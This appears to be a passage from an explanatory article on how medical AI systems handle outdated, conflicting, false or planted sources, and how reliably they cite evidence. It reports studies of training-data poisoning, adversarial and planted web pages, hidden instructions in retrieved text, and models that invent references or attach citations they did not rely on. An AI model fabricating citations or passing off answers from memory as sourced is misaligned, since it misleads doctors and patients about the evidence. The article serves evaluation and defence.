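An earlier test, DriftMedQA, examined whether models reject old advice when presented with it. In *Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2025) took 195 current recommendations, 129 on infectious and 66 on chronic diseases, and wrote an "outdated" counterpart for each by hand, for example by changing an age limit or swapping one drug for another. A language model then turned each current and outdated version into 11 short patient scenarios, ten of them with a social or psychological complication, such as a patient who has diagnosed himself. The model under test had to endorse or reject the advice in each of the resulting 4,290 scenarios.

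GPT-4o endorsed 90% of the current advice but rejected only 39.5% of the outdated advice. Its average of 65% was the best of the seven models, and random guessing would score 50%. The researchers also measured how often a model contradicted itself:

conflict ratio = pairs where the model endorses both versions / pairs where it endorses at least one

A ratio of 0 means that the model never endorses both. Wu, Xu and colleagues then tried two remedies on three small models. One was retrieval from a collection of the 195 current recommendations. The other was preference training, which adjusts a model's parameters to favour one answer over another, here the current advice over the outdated advice.

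| Method | Conflict ratio, Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.45 |
| Retrieval alone | 0.70 |
| Preference training alone | 0.43 |
| Both | 0.26 |

Retrieval alone made Llama-3-8B contradict itself more often, even though the search found the right recommendation 92% of the time. The old and new versions of a recommendation use nearly the same words, so a retrieved text about the right drug and the right patients may have looked like support for the wrong dose. Retrieval also made Ministral-8B worse, raising its ratio from 0.34 to 0.40, although it helped most of the other models. The combination worked best for all three models tested with it, and lowered Ministral-8B's ratio to 0.10.

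This combination would be hard to use in an outbreak. The researchers trained each model until it had memorised all 195 pairs, then tested it on scenarios built from the same pairs, so the result does not show that the model would handle a recommendation it had not trained on. The outdated advice was also invented, so the models had probably never learned it as a real guideline. The models are all old now, and the test is better evidence that they accepted plausible advice too readily than that they retained obsolete medicine.

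### When the retrieved documents disagree

In the teacher's case, the search could return both CDC pages, since the 2022 version is still in the agency's online archive. *Contradictions in Context* (Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues, 2025) studied this kind of disagreement by asking five models six standard questions about each of 1,476 medicines, such as how to take it and what side effects it has. The reference answers came from Australian patient leaflets. For each question, the models received five PubMed abstracts, chosen as the most similar to the question, the most contradictory to the other abstracts, or the least contradictory to them. A separate classifier estimated the contradictions by comparing sentences.

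The researchers scored the answers mainly with ROUGE-1, which measures how many words an answer shares with the leaflet. All five models did worse with the most contradictory abstracts. The paper reports an average drop of 18.2%, but its table shows a drop of about 13%, from 0.131 to 0.114.

Contradiction probably caused only a small part of that drop. The average score was nearly as low, at 0.118, with the least contradictory abstracts. Both sets were less similar to the question than the abstracts in the first condition, so most of the drop may have come from less relevant text. Shared words are also a poor measure of medical accuracy, because "take with food" and "do not take with food" share most of their words but have opposite meanings.

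Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026) ran a clearer test in *When Evidence Conflicts*, using 920 yes-or-no health questions, each with one web page that supported the right answer and one that contradicted it. Six small open models averaged 82.4% accuracy without any documents and 91.6% with only the correct page. With both pages, they averaged 82.5% if the correct one came first and 71.4% if it came second. Reversing the order changed between 11% and 25% of a model's answers. When the pages disagreed, retrieval brought almost no benefit on average even in the better order, and a doctor could get a different answer because the search engine had swapped two results.

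A system could abstain when its sources conflict. Han and colleagues trained a detector to predict which answers were confidently wrong and combined its score with the model's confidence. When the wrong page came first and the system answered only about half the questions, the combined score raised accuracy on those questions by 10.4 points over confidence alone. But they trained a separate detector for each arrangement of documents, and in real use the position of the wrong page is unknown. A detector trained on other arrangements was worse at spotting errors than the model's confidence.

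Reporting the disagreement is often better than abstaining, but models do not do this reliably. *ConflictScore* (2026) gave GPT-5.4 Mini and two other models contradictory passages and asked for a short report on each of 100 topics. The models often committed to one side, even with detailed instructions to hedge and point out conflicts. *ARCagent* (2026) keeps a register of known conflicts between guidelines so that the system can report them. When asked about graded exercise therapy, on which British and German bodies disagree, it presents both positions with their sources. Such a register suits long-running disputes better than new ones.

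### Should a model always prefer the newer text?

The newer of the two CDC pages is right, but models also make the serious error of giving up correct answers when shown outdated guidance. Ahmed and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 a single outdated document for each of 83 medical questions it had answered correctly without help, and it abandoned 74 of its answers. Among smaller models, outdated text overturned 30% of Llama's answers and 37% of Qwen's, even when the prompt did not tell them to trust it. Models also followed current documents in at least 97% of trials, so they seem to follow whatever document they are given, regardless of its age.

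Dating each document is not enough to stop models from following outdated advice. Ahmed and colleagues gave models the same old text with two different question dates, one when the text was still valid and one when it was out of date. The models' answers changed little. But when the prompt stated when the old advice had stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the current answer in all 50 cases and Llama-3.1-70B in 47 or 50, depending on the format. The archived CDC page is dated 11 August 2022 but has no notice that the rule has ended. A hospital could add "replaced on 1 March 2024" to its own copy, which would take a minute and might help more than using a better model.

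A preference for recent dates can also mislead. In *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) had seven models, now old, rank passages by relevance, then repeated the test with invented publication dates. Every model moved passages with newer dates up the list, in one case by 95 places. A clinic could exploit this to move its page up the rankings by changing only the date.

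Even a genuinely new text may be worse than the one before it. A preprint from last week might, for example, have followed 18 students with Covid-19, found that none had a positive rapid test on day 3, and concluded that people can return to work that day even with a fever. A chatbot that always follows the newest text would send the teacher's feverish colleague back to school. But with only 18 students in the study, up to about 15% of similar people could still test positive on day 3, and the study provides no evidence about older people. The CDC's rule is older but is based on far more evidence.

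Advice on blood sugar in intensive care also changed. In 2001 a trial at one Belgian hospital suggested that very tight control saved lives, and many hospitals adopted it. In 2009 the much larger NICE-SUGAR trial, which Wu, Xu and colleagues cite as an example of a reversal, found that tight control increased deaths. A model that always preferred the newest evidence would have correctly advised against tight control in 2010, but it would have wrongly recommended it in 2002.

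A better test than date alone is whether the newer text has the authority to replace the older one. A new edition of a guideline from the same body replaces the previous edition, at least as a statement of what that body recommends. A single study does not replace a guideline, although it may be a reason to revise it. *Toward Vibe Medicine* (2026) describes a system that settles conflicts by the guideline's authority, date and supporting evidence. A system needs more than the date to apply such a rule. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) stores the issuing organisation, version, region, patient group and conditions with each piece of evidence, which would also help to catch answers that leave out a recommendation's conditions.

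## When the retrieved text is false

A system can find the newest document from the right organisation, apply every condition in it, and still give a wrong answer because the document is wrong. On 28 March 2020, for example, WHO said on social media that Covid-19 was not airborne. It later accepted that the virus spreads through the air.

That was an honest error, but text can be false for other reasons. A journal may retract a paper after people have started to rely on it, as the Lancet did with its hydroxychloroquine study. A clinic may distort the evidence to sell a treatment. Some text is false on purpose, including hoaxes, which their authors usually want readers to discover, and text planted secretly to change a system's answers. *Generative AI and health misinformation*, a 2026 review, similarly separates the passive repetition of false claims from deliberate manipulation.

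A model can repeat even an obvious joke as fact. For April Fool's Day in 2006, the medical journal BMJ described "motivational deficiency disorder", a fake disease of extreme laziness. A system might retrieve the passage about symptoms without the date.

### Why a new disease is more exposed

A false page about diabetes is ranked against thousands of sound ones, but if only three pages about a new disease exist and the system keeps the best five, all three go into the prompt, whatever their quality. The usual ranking methods do not solve this because they measure how well a page matches the question, not whether it is true. *Evaluating Factual Density in Multi-Source RAG* (2026) reports that these methods can push authoritative evidence down the list even when it is on topic.

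The model also has no stored knowledge to check the pages against. False text is more common early on. The first studies are small, so honest errors are likely, and nobody has had time to retract anything. Sellers quickly start promoting their products, and anyone who plants a false page has few other pages to compete with. *HealthContradict* points out that during a medical crisis, unverified claims can reach both the passages a model retrieves and the text developers use to train the next model.

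### Bixonimania

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented a disease called bixonimania to show her students how text from the web ends up in a chatbot's answers. It supposedly causes sore eyes, pink eyelids and dark skin around the eyes in people who spend too long in front of screens. Her team put two posts on the blogging site Medium, the first in March 2024, and two papers on a preprint server, dated 26 April and 6 May.

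The papers contained many clues that they were fake. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates roughly as "lying loser", and his university and its city do not exist. One title includes the phrase "r-BS design". The text states that the whole paper is made up, including its 50 patients. The acknowledgements include thanks to colleagues on the Starship Enterprise, and some of the funding is credited to a foundation named after Sideshow Bob, a villain in The Simpsons. The disease's name is also suspicious, because doctors use the ending "-mania" for psychiatric conditions, not skin conditions.

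In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström says she expected some kind of filter to stop the preprints. She also thought the word had too few mentions for chatbots to pick it up.

Chris Stokel-Walker's April 2026 report in Nature includes chatbot answers from April 2024, which Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* repeats. Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit. Tangermann's *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI* reports that the AI search engine Perplexity also treated the disease as real.

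Some of these answers were to questions that named the disease, which makes the mistake easier to understand. Others were to questions about discoloured eyelids and blue light. In Osmanovic Thunström's tests, chatbots first suggested common problems such as conjunctivitis and allergies, and suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled those out and mentioned her screen time.

Bixonimania appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, Cureus, in November 2024. *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024) examined 250 patients with dark circles under their eyes at an Indian hospital. It called bixonimania "an emerging form" of the condition, with a reference, and added that research on the mechanism was under way. The claim may have looked plausible because patients in the study with more severe dark circles reported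 more screen time. Osmanovic Thunström says that the citation made chatbots more likely to treat the disease as real.

After Nature asked about the article, the journal retracted it on 30 March 2026, 16 months after publication. According to the retraction notice, the article had three irrelevant references, "including one reference to a fictitious disease".

That same month, a ChatGPT response to Nature described bixonimania as "probably a made-up, fringe, or pseudoscientific label". A few days later, another response described it as a real disease. OpenAI said its technology had become better at giving safe, accurate medical information. Several chatbots began to give correct answers after Nature's report, but this is weak evidence of better judgement because searches for bixonimania now return articles about the hoax.

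### Did it come through search or through training?

The earliest answers almost certainly came from live search, because the chatbots were describing the disease within weeks of the first blog post, too soon for a new model to have been trained on it. The first preprint is dated 26 April, so for most of April the chatbots could have found only the blog posts.

By 2026 the models could also have learned about the disease from their training data. Osmanovic Thunström planned the experiment with this possibility in mind. Many developers take training text from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of web pages. The published answers do not show whether the models relied on training data, search results or both in 2026. Finding out would require switching off search and comparing models trained before and after March 2024. ChatGPT's different answers on different days don't show this either, because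 it may have searched on only one of those days, or the answer may have varied by chance.

False training text is a serious risk. NYU Langone summarises a *Nature Medicine* study in which corrupting as little as 0.001% of the training data significantly raised the risk of medical harm. According to *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, the corrupted models could still do well on common tests. The article also says that hidden instructions in retrieved pages, which can change the model's behaviour, are often a more pressing risk for products that search.

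### False claims in hospital notes

The bixonimania preprints were formatted as scientific papers, and a professional format may itself make a model less careful. Omar, Sorin and colleagues examined this in a study published in The Lancet Digital Health in February 2026. According to Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, they gave models three kinds of text: real hospital discharge notes with a single false recommendation added by doctors, health myths from Reddit, and 300 short clinical scenarios written by doctors.

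The basic prompt asked the model to identify anything medically incorrect or fabricated. Other versions added a bad argument for the false claim, such as that many people believed it. Dennstädt reports in *Medical False Statements* that the researchers ran more than 3.4 million queries on 20 models.

With the basic prompt, models accepted the false claim in 46.1% of cases when it was in a discharge note, but in 8.9% when it came from Reddit. The overall rate was about 32%, according to Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026). One altered note advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk, and several models accepted this advice.

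Eyal Klang, who co-led the study, concludes that the way a claim is written matters more to these models than whether it is correct. He may be right, but the Reddit claims and the claims in the hospital notes differed in more than how they were written. The Reddit claims were popular myths that models had probably seen debunked many times, while doctors had made up the claims in the notes. Models also accepted relatively few false claims in the clinical scenarios, even though doctors had written those too. Models may accept false claims in hospital notes partly because one odd line in a long note is easy to miss.

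The tests with bad arguments give clearer evidence, because the claims stayed the same while the wording around them changed. Acceptance fell by almost 20 percentage points when the prompt added that many people supported a claim, but rose when it added that an experienced senior clinician had confirmed the claim. That is worrying for outbreaks, when a confident expert may be the only source.

Larger models generally did better. GPT-4o accepted 10.6% of the false claims, while Gemma-3-4b, a small open model, accepted more than 60%. Extra training on medical text did not reliably help. Newer models may well do better, but the basic prompt here included an instruction to look for fabrications, which users don't ordinarily give.

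### Tests with wrong or planted passages

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025) gave models a health question, such as whether zinc supplements improve pregnancy, along with a single document that human assessors had already labelled as helpful or harmful. The harmful documents were real web pages that contradicted the medical consensus. The table shows how often the models' answers agreed with that consensus on 27 general health questions.

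| Model | No document (%) | Helpful document (%) | Harmful document (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 88.9 | 98.2 | 37.7 |
| GPT-5 | 81.6 | 98.7 | 43.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 70.4 | 97.4 | 36.0 |

One harmful page cut GPT-5's accuracy almost in half. Accuracy was lowest with a set of documents written to support the wrong answer. Even without a document, GPT-4.1 scored only 66.7% when the user's question was worded as if the wrong answer were true.

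Models in the study coped much better when the prompt included helpful documents alongside the harmful ones. They also resisted misinformation about Covid-19 better than misinformation about other health topics. The researchers suggest that safety training explains this difference, but the models had also learned from about five years of writing about Covid-19. In the first month of an outbreak, a model would have neither advantage, and there may be no helpful document to accompany the harmful one.

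*MedMeta* (Ha, Favre and Portet, 2026) included a test in which every document was false. The researchers took 81 published meta-analyses, gave models the abstracts of the underlying studies, and asked for an overall conclusion. A panel of three language models scored the conclusions from 0 to 5. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 3.16 with the correct abstracts, 2.10 with only the title of the meta-analysis, and 1.01 when the researchers reversed the factual claims in all the abstracts. All seven models tested did worse with reversed abstracts than with no abstracts.

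This test is harsh because all the abstracts were wrong, so a model could have noticed only by using its stored knowledge. A human reader new to the subject would probably have failed too, and every reader is new to a disease that is three weeks old.

Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, tested a situation closer to that of a new disease. They replaced the treatment in reports of real clinical trials with an invented word such as "blirbex", an unrelated drug, an object such as a bowling ball, or a poison such as mustard gas. They then asked nine models whether the treatment raised or lowered some outcome, with "uncertain" also allowed as an answer.

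Without the trial reports, the models were more likely to choose "uncertain" for the fake treatments than for the real ones. With the reports, they mostly answered as if the fake treatments were real, even when the treatment was a poison. A prompt that told them to be sceptical helped only a little. With it, the average model's rate of choosing "uncertain" was less than 13 percentage points higher for the fake treatments than for the real ones.

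The researchers also examined one small model's internal representations as it processed text about a trial of a toaster. After about six mentions, its representation of "toaster" resembled that of a real treatment. In another experiment, a second model flagged implausible evidence and passed on a warning. The two models that received such warnings identified the problem more often but still tended to follow the implausible evidence.

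The questions asked what the given studies showed, so reporting that accurately was part of the task. A doctor would still expect a warning about mustard gas. "Blirbex" is a harder case, because the name of nirmatrelvir, an effective drug for Covid-19, would have been just as meaningless to a model trained before 2021. A model that rejected every treatment missing from its training data would also have rejected nirmatrelvir.

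### Five copies of one source

By the end of 2024, a search for bixonimania could have found two blog posts, two preprints and a journal article. All five trace back to one group of researchers, so they are not independent sources.

Suppose a page asserts a claim with probability 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.3 if it is false. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, then gives

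odds after reading = odds before reading × (0.9 / 0.3)

If the first page multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 3, even odds become 3:1, a probability of 75%. Four more pages that copy the first without checking it would repeat the claim whether or not it was true, so the probability stays at 75%. A system that treats the five pages as independent multiplies the odds by 3 five times, which gives 243:1, or 99.6%.

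A starting probability of 50% is generous for a disease that nobody has heard of. If the claim starts at 1%, one page raises it to about 3%, and four copies of that page leave it there. A system that counted all five pages as independent would raise it to 71%.

Some copies do add evidence. If an editor is twice as likely to let through a true claim as a false one, that editor's repeating a claim doubles its odds of being true, from 3:1 (75%) to 6:1 (86%). Peer review should have given the Cureus article some extra weight, but the article evidently deserved none, because checking the reference would have exposed the hoax.

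One reliable source can be stronger evidence than several mediocre ones. Suppose a health agency would announce an outbreak with probability 0.9 if the outbreak were real and 0.01 if it were not. If the outbreak had a 50% chance of being real beforehand, the announcement alone raises that to about 99%, or odds of 90:1.

### Defences and their costs

A language model does not carry out this calculation, but a developer could group pages by origin before the model reads them. Software can easily find identical wording and follow citations, but recognising a paraphrase with no reference is harder. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* recommends checking where retrieved content came from. Such a check could have shown that the five documents on bixonimania had one source.

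Reports of real outbreaks also often start with one source. To be 95% sure using only pages like the one in the calculation, a system would need three independent ones (27:1, or 96%). A fixed rule requiring three independent sources would have rejected the Hondius outbreak on 5 May 2026, so the system also has to account for how reliable each source is.

A closed list of approved sources would have kept out the blog posts and probably the preprints. It might have let in the Cureus article, which was peer-reviewed and available in PubMed Central. Such a list also makes a system less useful. In *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*, two models did slightly worse on comprehension, reasoning and recall when they searched a collection of guidelines than when they didn't. Sometimes they declined to answer because the excerpts lacked the information, in one case about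 which cells HIV mainly infects, a fact found in any textbook. In an outbreak, a list without preprint servers would also exclude work such as the genetic analysis from the Hondius.

Checking for retractions is easy, and there is little reason not to do it, provided that the system looks up each paper's status instead of relying on the model's memory. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, tested three models without internet access on 161 well-known retracted articles. In 82% to 88% of cases, the models wrongly classed the article as not retracted. When they did identify a retraction, the reason they gave was often wrong. There were only 55 false alarms among 34,070 sound articles. A system that relied on a model's memory would therefore miss most retracted articles, though it would seldom discard sound ones.

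Even a perfect check for retractions can catch a false paper only after it has been retracted. The Lancet's hydroxychloroquine study was retracted after about two weeks, and the Cureus article after 16 months. Many false web pages never get a retraction notice.

A system can also abstain when its sources seem unreliable, but one that abstains too often is useless. MediPhi, a medical model in the Lancet Digital Health study, accepted none of the false claims, but only because it refused to answer almost everything.

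More selective distrust has a drawback too, because some rumours are true. *An Evidence-Grounded Retrieval-Augmented Transformer Framework for Health Misinformation Verification* (2026) describes a system called TrumorGPT that is meant to confirm true rumours, or "trumors", as well as catch false ones. On 30 December 2019 Li Wenliang, an eye doctor in Wuhan, warned colleagues in a private chat about patients with an illness like SARS. A few days later the police reprimanded him for spreading false rumours. A system that relied only on the local authorities would have classed his warning as false, and one that required a peer-reviewed paper could not have confirmed it for weeks.

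Chatbots would often do better to report an uncertain claim along with its source. Asked about bixonimania, a chatbot could have answered that the only evidence was two blog posts and two preprints from the same group, and that no one else had reported a patient. Asked about the outbreak in Wuhan, it could have answered that there were unconfirmed reports of a serious pneumonia of unknown cause.

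How much evidence a doctor needs also depends on how much harm an error would do. One doubtful report may be enough reason to wear a mask and ask a patient about recent travel, since these precautions do little harm if the rumour is false. A doctor needs much better evidence before prescribing an unfamiliar drug.

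## Whether citations support the answer

The Cureus article's reference for bixonimania led to a real document whose authors had made the disease up, so checking that a link works is not enough. The table lists five separate tests for a citation, each with an example that fails it but passes all the tests above it.

| Question | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| Does the cited work exist? | A chatbot cites a paper on rosacea that nobody wrote |
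| Is it relevant? | A claim about a muscle disease carries the PubMed number of a paper from another specialty |
| Does it support the claim? | An answer recommends a dose for one type of defibrillator, but the source covers only another type |
| Did the model rely on it? | A model answers from stored knowledge that measles spreads through the air, then attaches a WHO page that happens to agree |
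| Is the work itself right? | A model reads the Lancet's hydroxychloroquine study and reports its result accurately |

A reader can open a cited source to check whether it exists, is relevant and supports the claim, but can't see whether the model relied on it. Judging whether the source is right requires other evidence. These conditions don't follow a strict order, because a model can rely on a source and still misread it. *When fluency outpaces provenance* adds that a source should also suit the user's situation.

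### References that do not exist

In February 2025, researchers asked five publicly available chatbots (Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok) 50 health questions each. Half of the 250 answers were problematic, meaning that they could plausibly lead someone to an ineffective treatment or to harm. BMJ Open published the audit in April 2026.

The researchers also asked the chatbots for ten scientific references at a time. The lists had a median completeness score of 40%, according to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*. ScienceAlert reports that none of the 25 lists was fully accurate and that the errors ranged from wrong authors and broken links to invented papers.

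The researchers designed the questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation, and they acknowledge that this may have overstated how often problematic answers occur. The design probably affected the references less, because a leading question about stem cells should not make a chatbot more likely to get an author's name wrong. But the chatbots are now nearly two years old, and the completeness score does not measure whether the cited papers supported the answers.

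Somewhat newer models still make up references. In *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information*, ChatGPT-5.2 made up 18.2% to 50.0% of its references, and DeepSeek-V3.2 made up 10.0% to 58.3%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 70% of the questions, which is less helpful but arguably safer.

### Real papers on the wrong subject

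PubMed numbers its papers more or less consecutively, so a plausible-looking number usually belongs to some paper. Ahmed, Dusanic and colleagues (2026), in *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI*, checked which papers such numbers belong to. They gave five models 36 scenarios about three pairs of rare nerve and muscle diseases that doctors easily confuse, such as myasthenia gravis and Lambert-Eaton syndrome. Rare diseases are like new ones in that the doctor has probably never seen a case.

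The researchers first ran four of the models without asking for citations, and none gave a relevant PubMed number. They then told three models to cite a PubMed number for every clinical claim.

| Model | PubMed numbers given | Relevant (%) | Paper from another field (%) | No such paper (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 577 | 15.3 | 78.9 | 5.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 415 | 11.8 | 79.8 | 8.4 |
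| DeepSeek-V3 | 163 | 10.4 | 82.8 | 6.7 |

A program that checked only whether each paper exists would have approved more than 90% of these citations. The standard for "relevant" was also loose, because any paper on a neuromuscular disease counted, whether or not it supported the claim. The models answered from stored knowledge, so the result is a good argument for retrieval.

Ahmed and colleagues' own system retrieves facts from a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts, each stored with the PubMed number of its source. All 203 papers it cited were relevant. To test support, GPT-4.1 compared 200 of the system's claims with the abstracts of the cited papers. The abstracts directly supported 53% of the claims and contradicted 1%. The other 46% were on topic but not stated in the abstract, although the full papers may have supported some of them. Ahmed and colleagues describe this result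 as 99% agreement, which counts every claim that the abstracts did not contradict.

An ordinary retrieval system with overlapping sources produced no verifiable citations because it received its passages without PubMed numbers and so had none to copy. A designer could attach the number to each passage, so the result doesn't support the researchers' conclusion that traceability requires a graph.

### Support per statement and per answer

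Researchers measure support in two ways:

support per statement = statements that at least one cited source supports / statements checked

support per answer = answers in which every statement has such support / answers checked

These can give very different impressions of the same system. Suppose an answer contains eight statements, and each has a 0.9 probability of being supported, independently of the others. The probability that all eight are supported is

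0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43

The company could truthfully advertise that sources support 90% of its statements, even though 57% of its answers contain at least one unsupported statement.

SourceCheckup, a test developed at Stanford University, reports both measures. Its researchers described the first results in Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024), and Nature Communications published the study in 2025. The test generates questions from Mayo Clinic pages for patients, UpToDate articles for doctors, and a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice. It then splits each model's answer into individual statements and checks every statement against the sources given in that answer.

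GPT-4 checked whether the citations supported the answers. Doctors reviewed hundreds of statements for comparison, and GPT-4 agreed with their consensus more often than the doctors agreed with one another. This is encouraging, but the comparison slightly favors GPT-4 because a consensus corrects for individual doctors' mistakes.

In one study, five models answered 1,200 questions, which gave more than 40,000 pairs of statements and sources. The four models without web search all invented a significant share of their links. Only about 10% of Gemini Pro's answers were fully supported by their sources. GPT-4 with web search gave working links, but up to 30% of its statements had no support in any of them, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one such statement. On questions based on Reddit, only 30% of its answers were fully supported.

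In one answer, GPT-4 with search recommended a starting dose of 360 joules for a monophasic defibrillator, which sends current through the heart in one direction. The source covered only biphasic defibrillators, which send current in both directions and use less energy. A doctor who glanced at the source would have seen that it was about defibrillators and might not have checked further.

These results also suggest that unsupported statements cluster in certain answers. If 70% of statements had support, and whether one had support were independent of the others, an answer with two statements would be fully supported only 49% of the time, and longer answers less often. Slightly more than half of GPT-4's answers were fully supported, although most presumably had more than two statements.

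The two measures are easy to confuse. Ahmed and colleagues write that SourceCheckup found 50–90% of responses "unsupported by their cited sources", but that figure includes any response with even one unsupported statement.

A model can judge whether sources support an answer only if it has access to them. Ahmed and colleagues had three models judge how verifiable answers were on a scale from 1 to 5. Answers without any verifiable citations averaged 4.34 when the plain model wrote them and 4.58 when the ordinary retrieval system did. When the researchers gave the judges a report on which cited papers existed and what they were about, the averages fell to 1.38 and 1.43. Without that report, the judges had apparently been rating how well referenced the answers looked.

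### Support in newer models

*Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues) reviewed 157 studies of retrieval in health care published from January 2024 to May 2026. Only 41 tested whether the answers were faithful to the retrieved evidence, and only 22 checked this in fine detail.

*Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed test of recent models. The researchers gave 14 models 222 questions, along with relevant sections of American guidelines on heart disease, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. The models had to attach an exact quotation to every clinical claim, so that a doctor could check it without opening another document. Software checked that each quotation appeared in the guideline, and a DeepSeek model judged whether the quotations supported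 every detail of the claim. Two of the researchers labelled 70 cases and mostly agreed with the DeepSeek model.

The last column of the table also counts claims for which the judge found the missing support elsewhere in the supplied sections.

| Model | Claims with an exact quotation (%) | Claims fully supported by their quotations (%) | Claims fully supported by the supplied text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
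| GPT-5 mini | 99.1 | 78.3 | 92.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3 | 75.6 | 92.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0 | 73.5 | 92.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 97.6 | 72.0 | 92.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0 | 37.1 | 85.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9 | 33.1 | 88.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5 | 24.9 | 38.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 36.3 | 13.2 | 29.3 |

Most recent models copied quotations accurately but often added details that the quotations didn't cover. Claude Opus 5, for example, advised a pregnant woman to take 81 mg of aspirin daily from 12 weeks of pregnancy to reduce her risk of pre-eclampsia. The quotation supported the dose and the purpose but not when to start. Claude Opus 5 wrote longer sentences than GPT-5.4, and longer sentences are harder to support in full, but its short sentences were also less well supported than GPT-5.4's.

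Its low score is less alarming because the guideline sections supported most of its claims, but the doctor would have to search those sections for the support, which the quotations were meant to make unnecessary. Explicitly asking for quotations that covered every point improved most models' scores, but some claims still lacked a supporting quotation.

These conditions are nearly ideal, since another model, GPT-4o mini, wrote the questions from the guidelines. In an outbreak, the supplied text might lack the needed detail, and if the model adds one, such as a starting date or an incubation period, it could come from an older disease.

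In September 2026, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues put 3,611 health questions to Google and examined its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above the search results (*Does the Citation Matter?*, 2026). An automatic checker found support for 47.1% of the cited statements it could check. The checker was stricter than human readers, so the researchers corrected for its errors and estimated that 56.7% were supported (95% confidence interval 45.3% to 68.6%). A fifth of all statements were factual claims without any citation.

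One parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The overview included advice to keep the child awake, which was not in any of the cited pages. The questions came from a test of chatbots and were longer than most Google searches, but results were similar for shorter questions.

The Google figure and those of Zhang and colleagues are not directly comparable. Google's model had to find its own sources, and the test by Zhang and colleagues required each claim to match a short quotation rather than a whole page.

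People misattribute claims too. *Med-V1* (2026) used a small model to compare about 57,000 statements in clinical guidelines with the articles they cited. Experts confirmed 32 cases in which the article contradicted the statement. The true number is probably higher, and the count excludes articles that merely failed to support the statement. The paper found that GPT-5 and GPT-4o still made fewer supported claims than human experts.

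### Did the model use the source?

A source can support a statement even if the model never used it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, distinguish citation correctness, which means that the source supports the statement, from citation faithfulness, which means that the model relied on the source. They call unfaithful citation post-rationalisation, in which the model reaches an answer from what it learned in training and then attaches a source that seems to match. In their experiments, up to 57% of citations were unfaithful.

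In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) later repeated this kind of test with an added control and found a much lower rate, with roughly one citation in seven unfaithful on questions based on Wikipedia. They also tested three search agents trained by rewarding correct answers. The agents were no more faithful than the model they were built from, and one was slightly worse. This makes sense, because such training rewards a right answer equally whether it came from the source or from memory. Neither study used medical questions, so the rate in medicine could be quite different.

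Faithfulness matters little to a doctor checking a single statement, as long as the source supports it, but it matters when guidance changes. In February 2024, a chatbot could have given the five-day isolation rule for Covid-19 from memory and then attached the CDC's page. The page would have supported the answer, so a test of support could not have revealed that the chatbot hadn't used it. After the CDC dropped the rule in March, a chatbot that still answered from memory would have given outdated advice with a link to a page that contradicted it.

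Post-rationalisation is probably most dangerous for diseases that the model's training data partly covers, such as Covid-19 or a hantavirus in a new setting. By contrast, if an answer gives the correct number of Hondius passengers who fell ill, that number almost certainly came from a retrieved document, because it wasn't in the training data.

Agnoli and colleagues scored Google's AI Overviews against criteria written by doctors. Overviews without citations did about as well as those with them, earning 40.4% of the available points for accuracy and completeness compared with 39.2%. The model may have answered mainly from stored knowledge and added citations later, or the sources may have been out of date or incomplete. The study cannot distinguish these explanations, but comparing the same model with and without search would help.

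### Do readers open the links?

There seem to be no published figures on how often clinicians open the links in an AI answer. The JAMA usage study counted clinicians' questions, and OpenEvidence presumably knows how often they click the links. For the general public, Agnoli and colleagues cite a Pew Research Center finding that Google users rarely check an AI summary against its sources.

In interviews for *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, American and Dutch doctors described checking answers against their own knowledge, rereading them or challenging the model with more questions. A Dutch doctor spoke of using "your own gut", which is least useful for a disease the doctor has never seen. Some also looked at the references, which gave them a sense of security. They considered the sources' reliability and methods, but this would not catch a claim that a reliable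 source fails to support.

Incomplete citations take time to check. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 cited "Wolfe et al., 2016" without a title, a PubMed search returned more than 600 results. Ahmed and colleagues estimate that identifying such a reference takes two to five minutes. At that rate, identifying eight in one answer would take 16 to 40 minutes, which is longer than many appointments.

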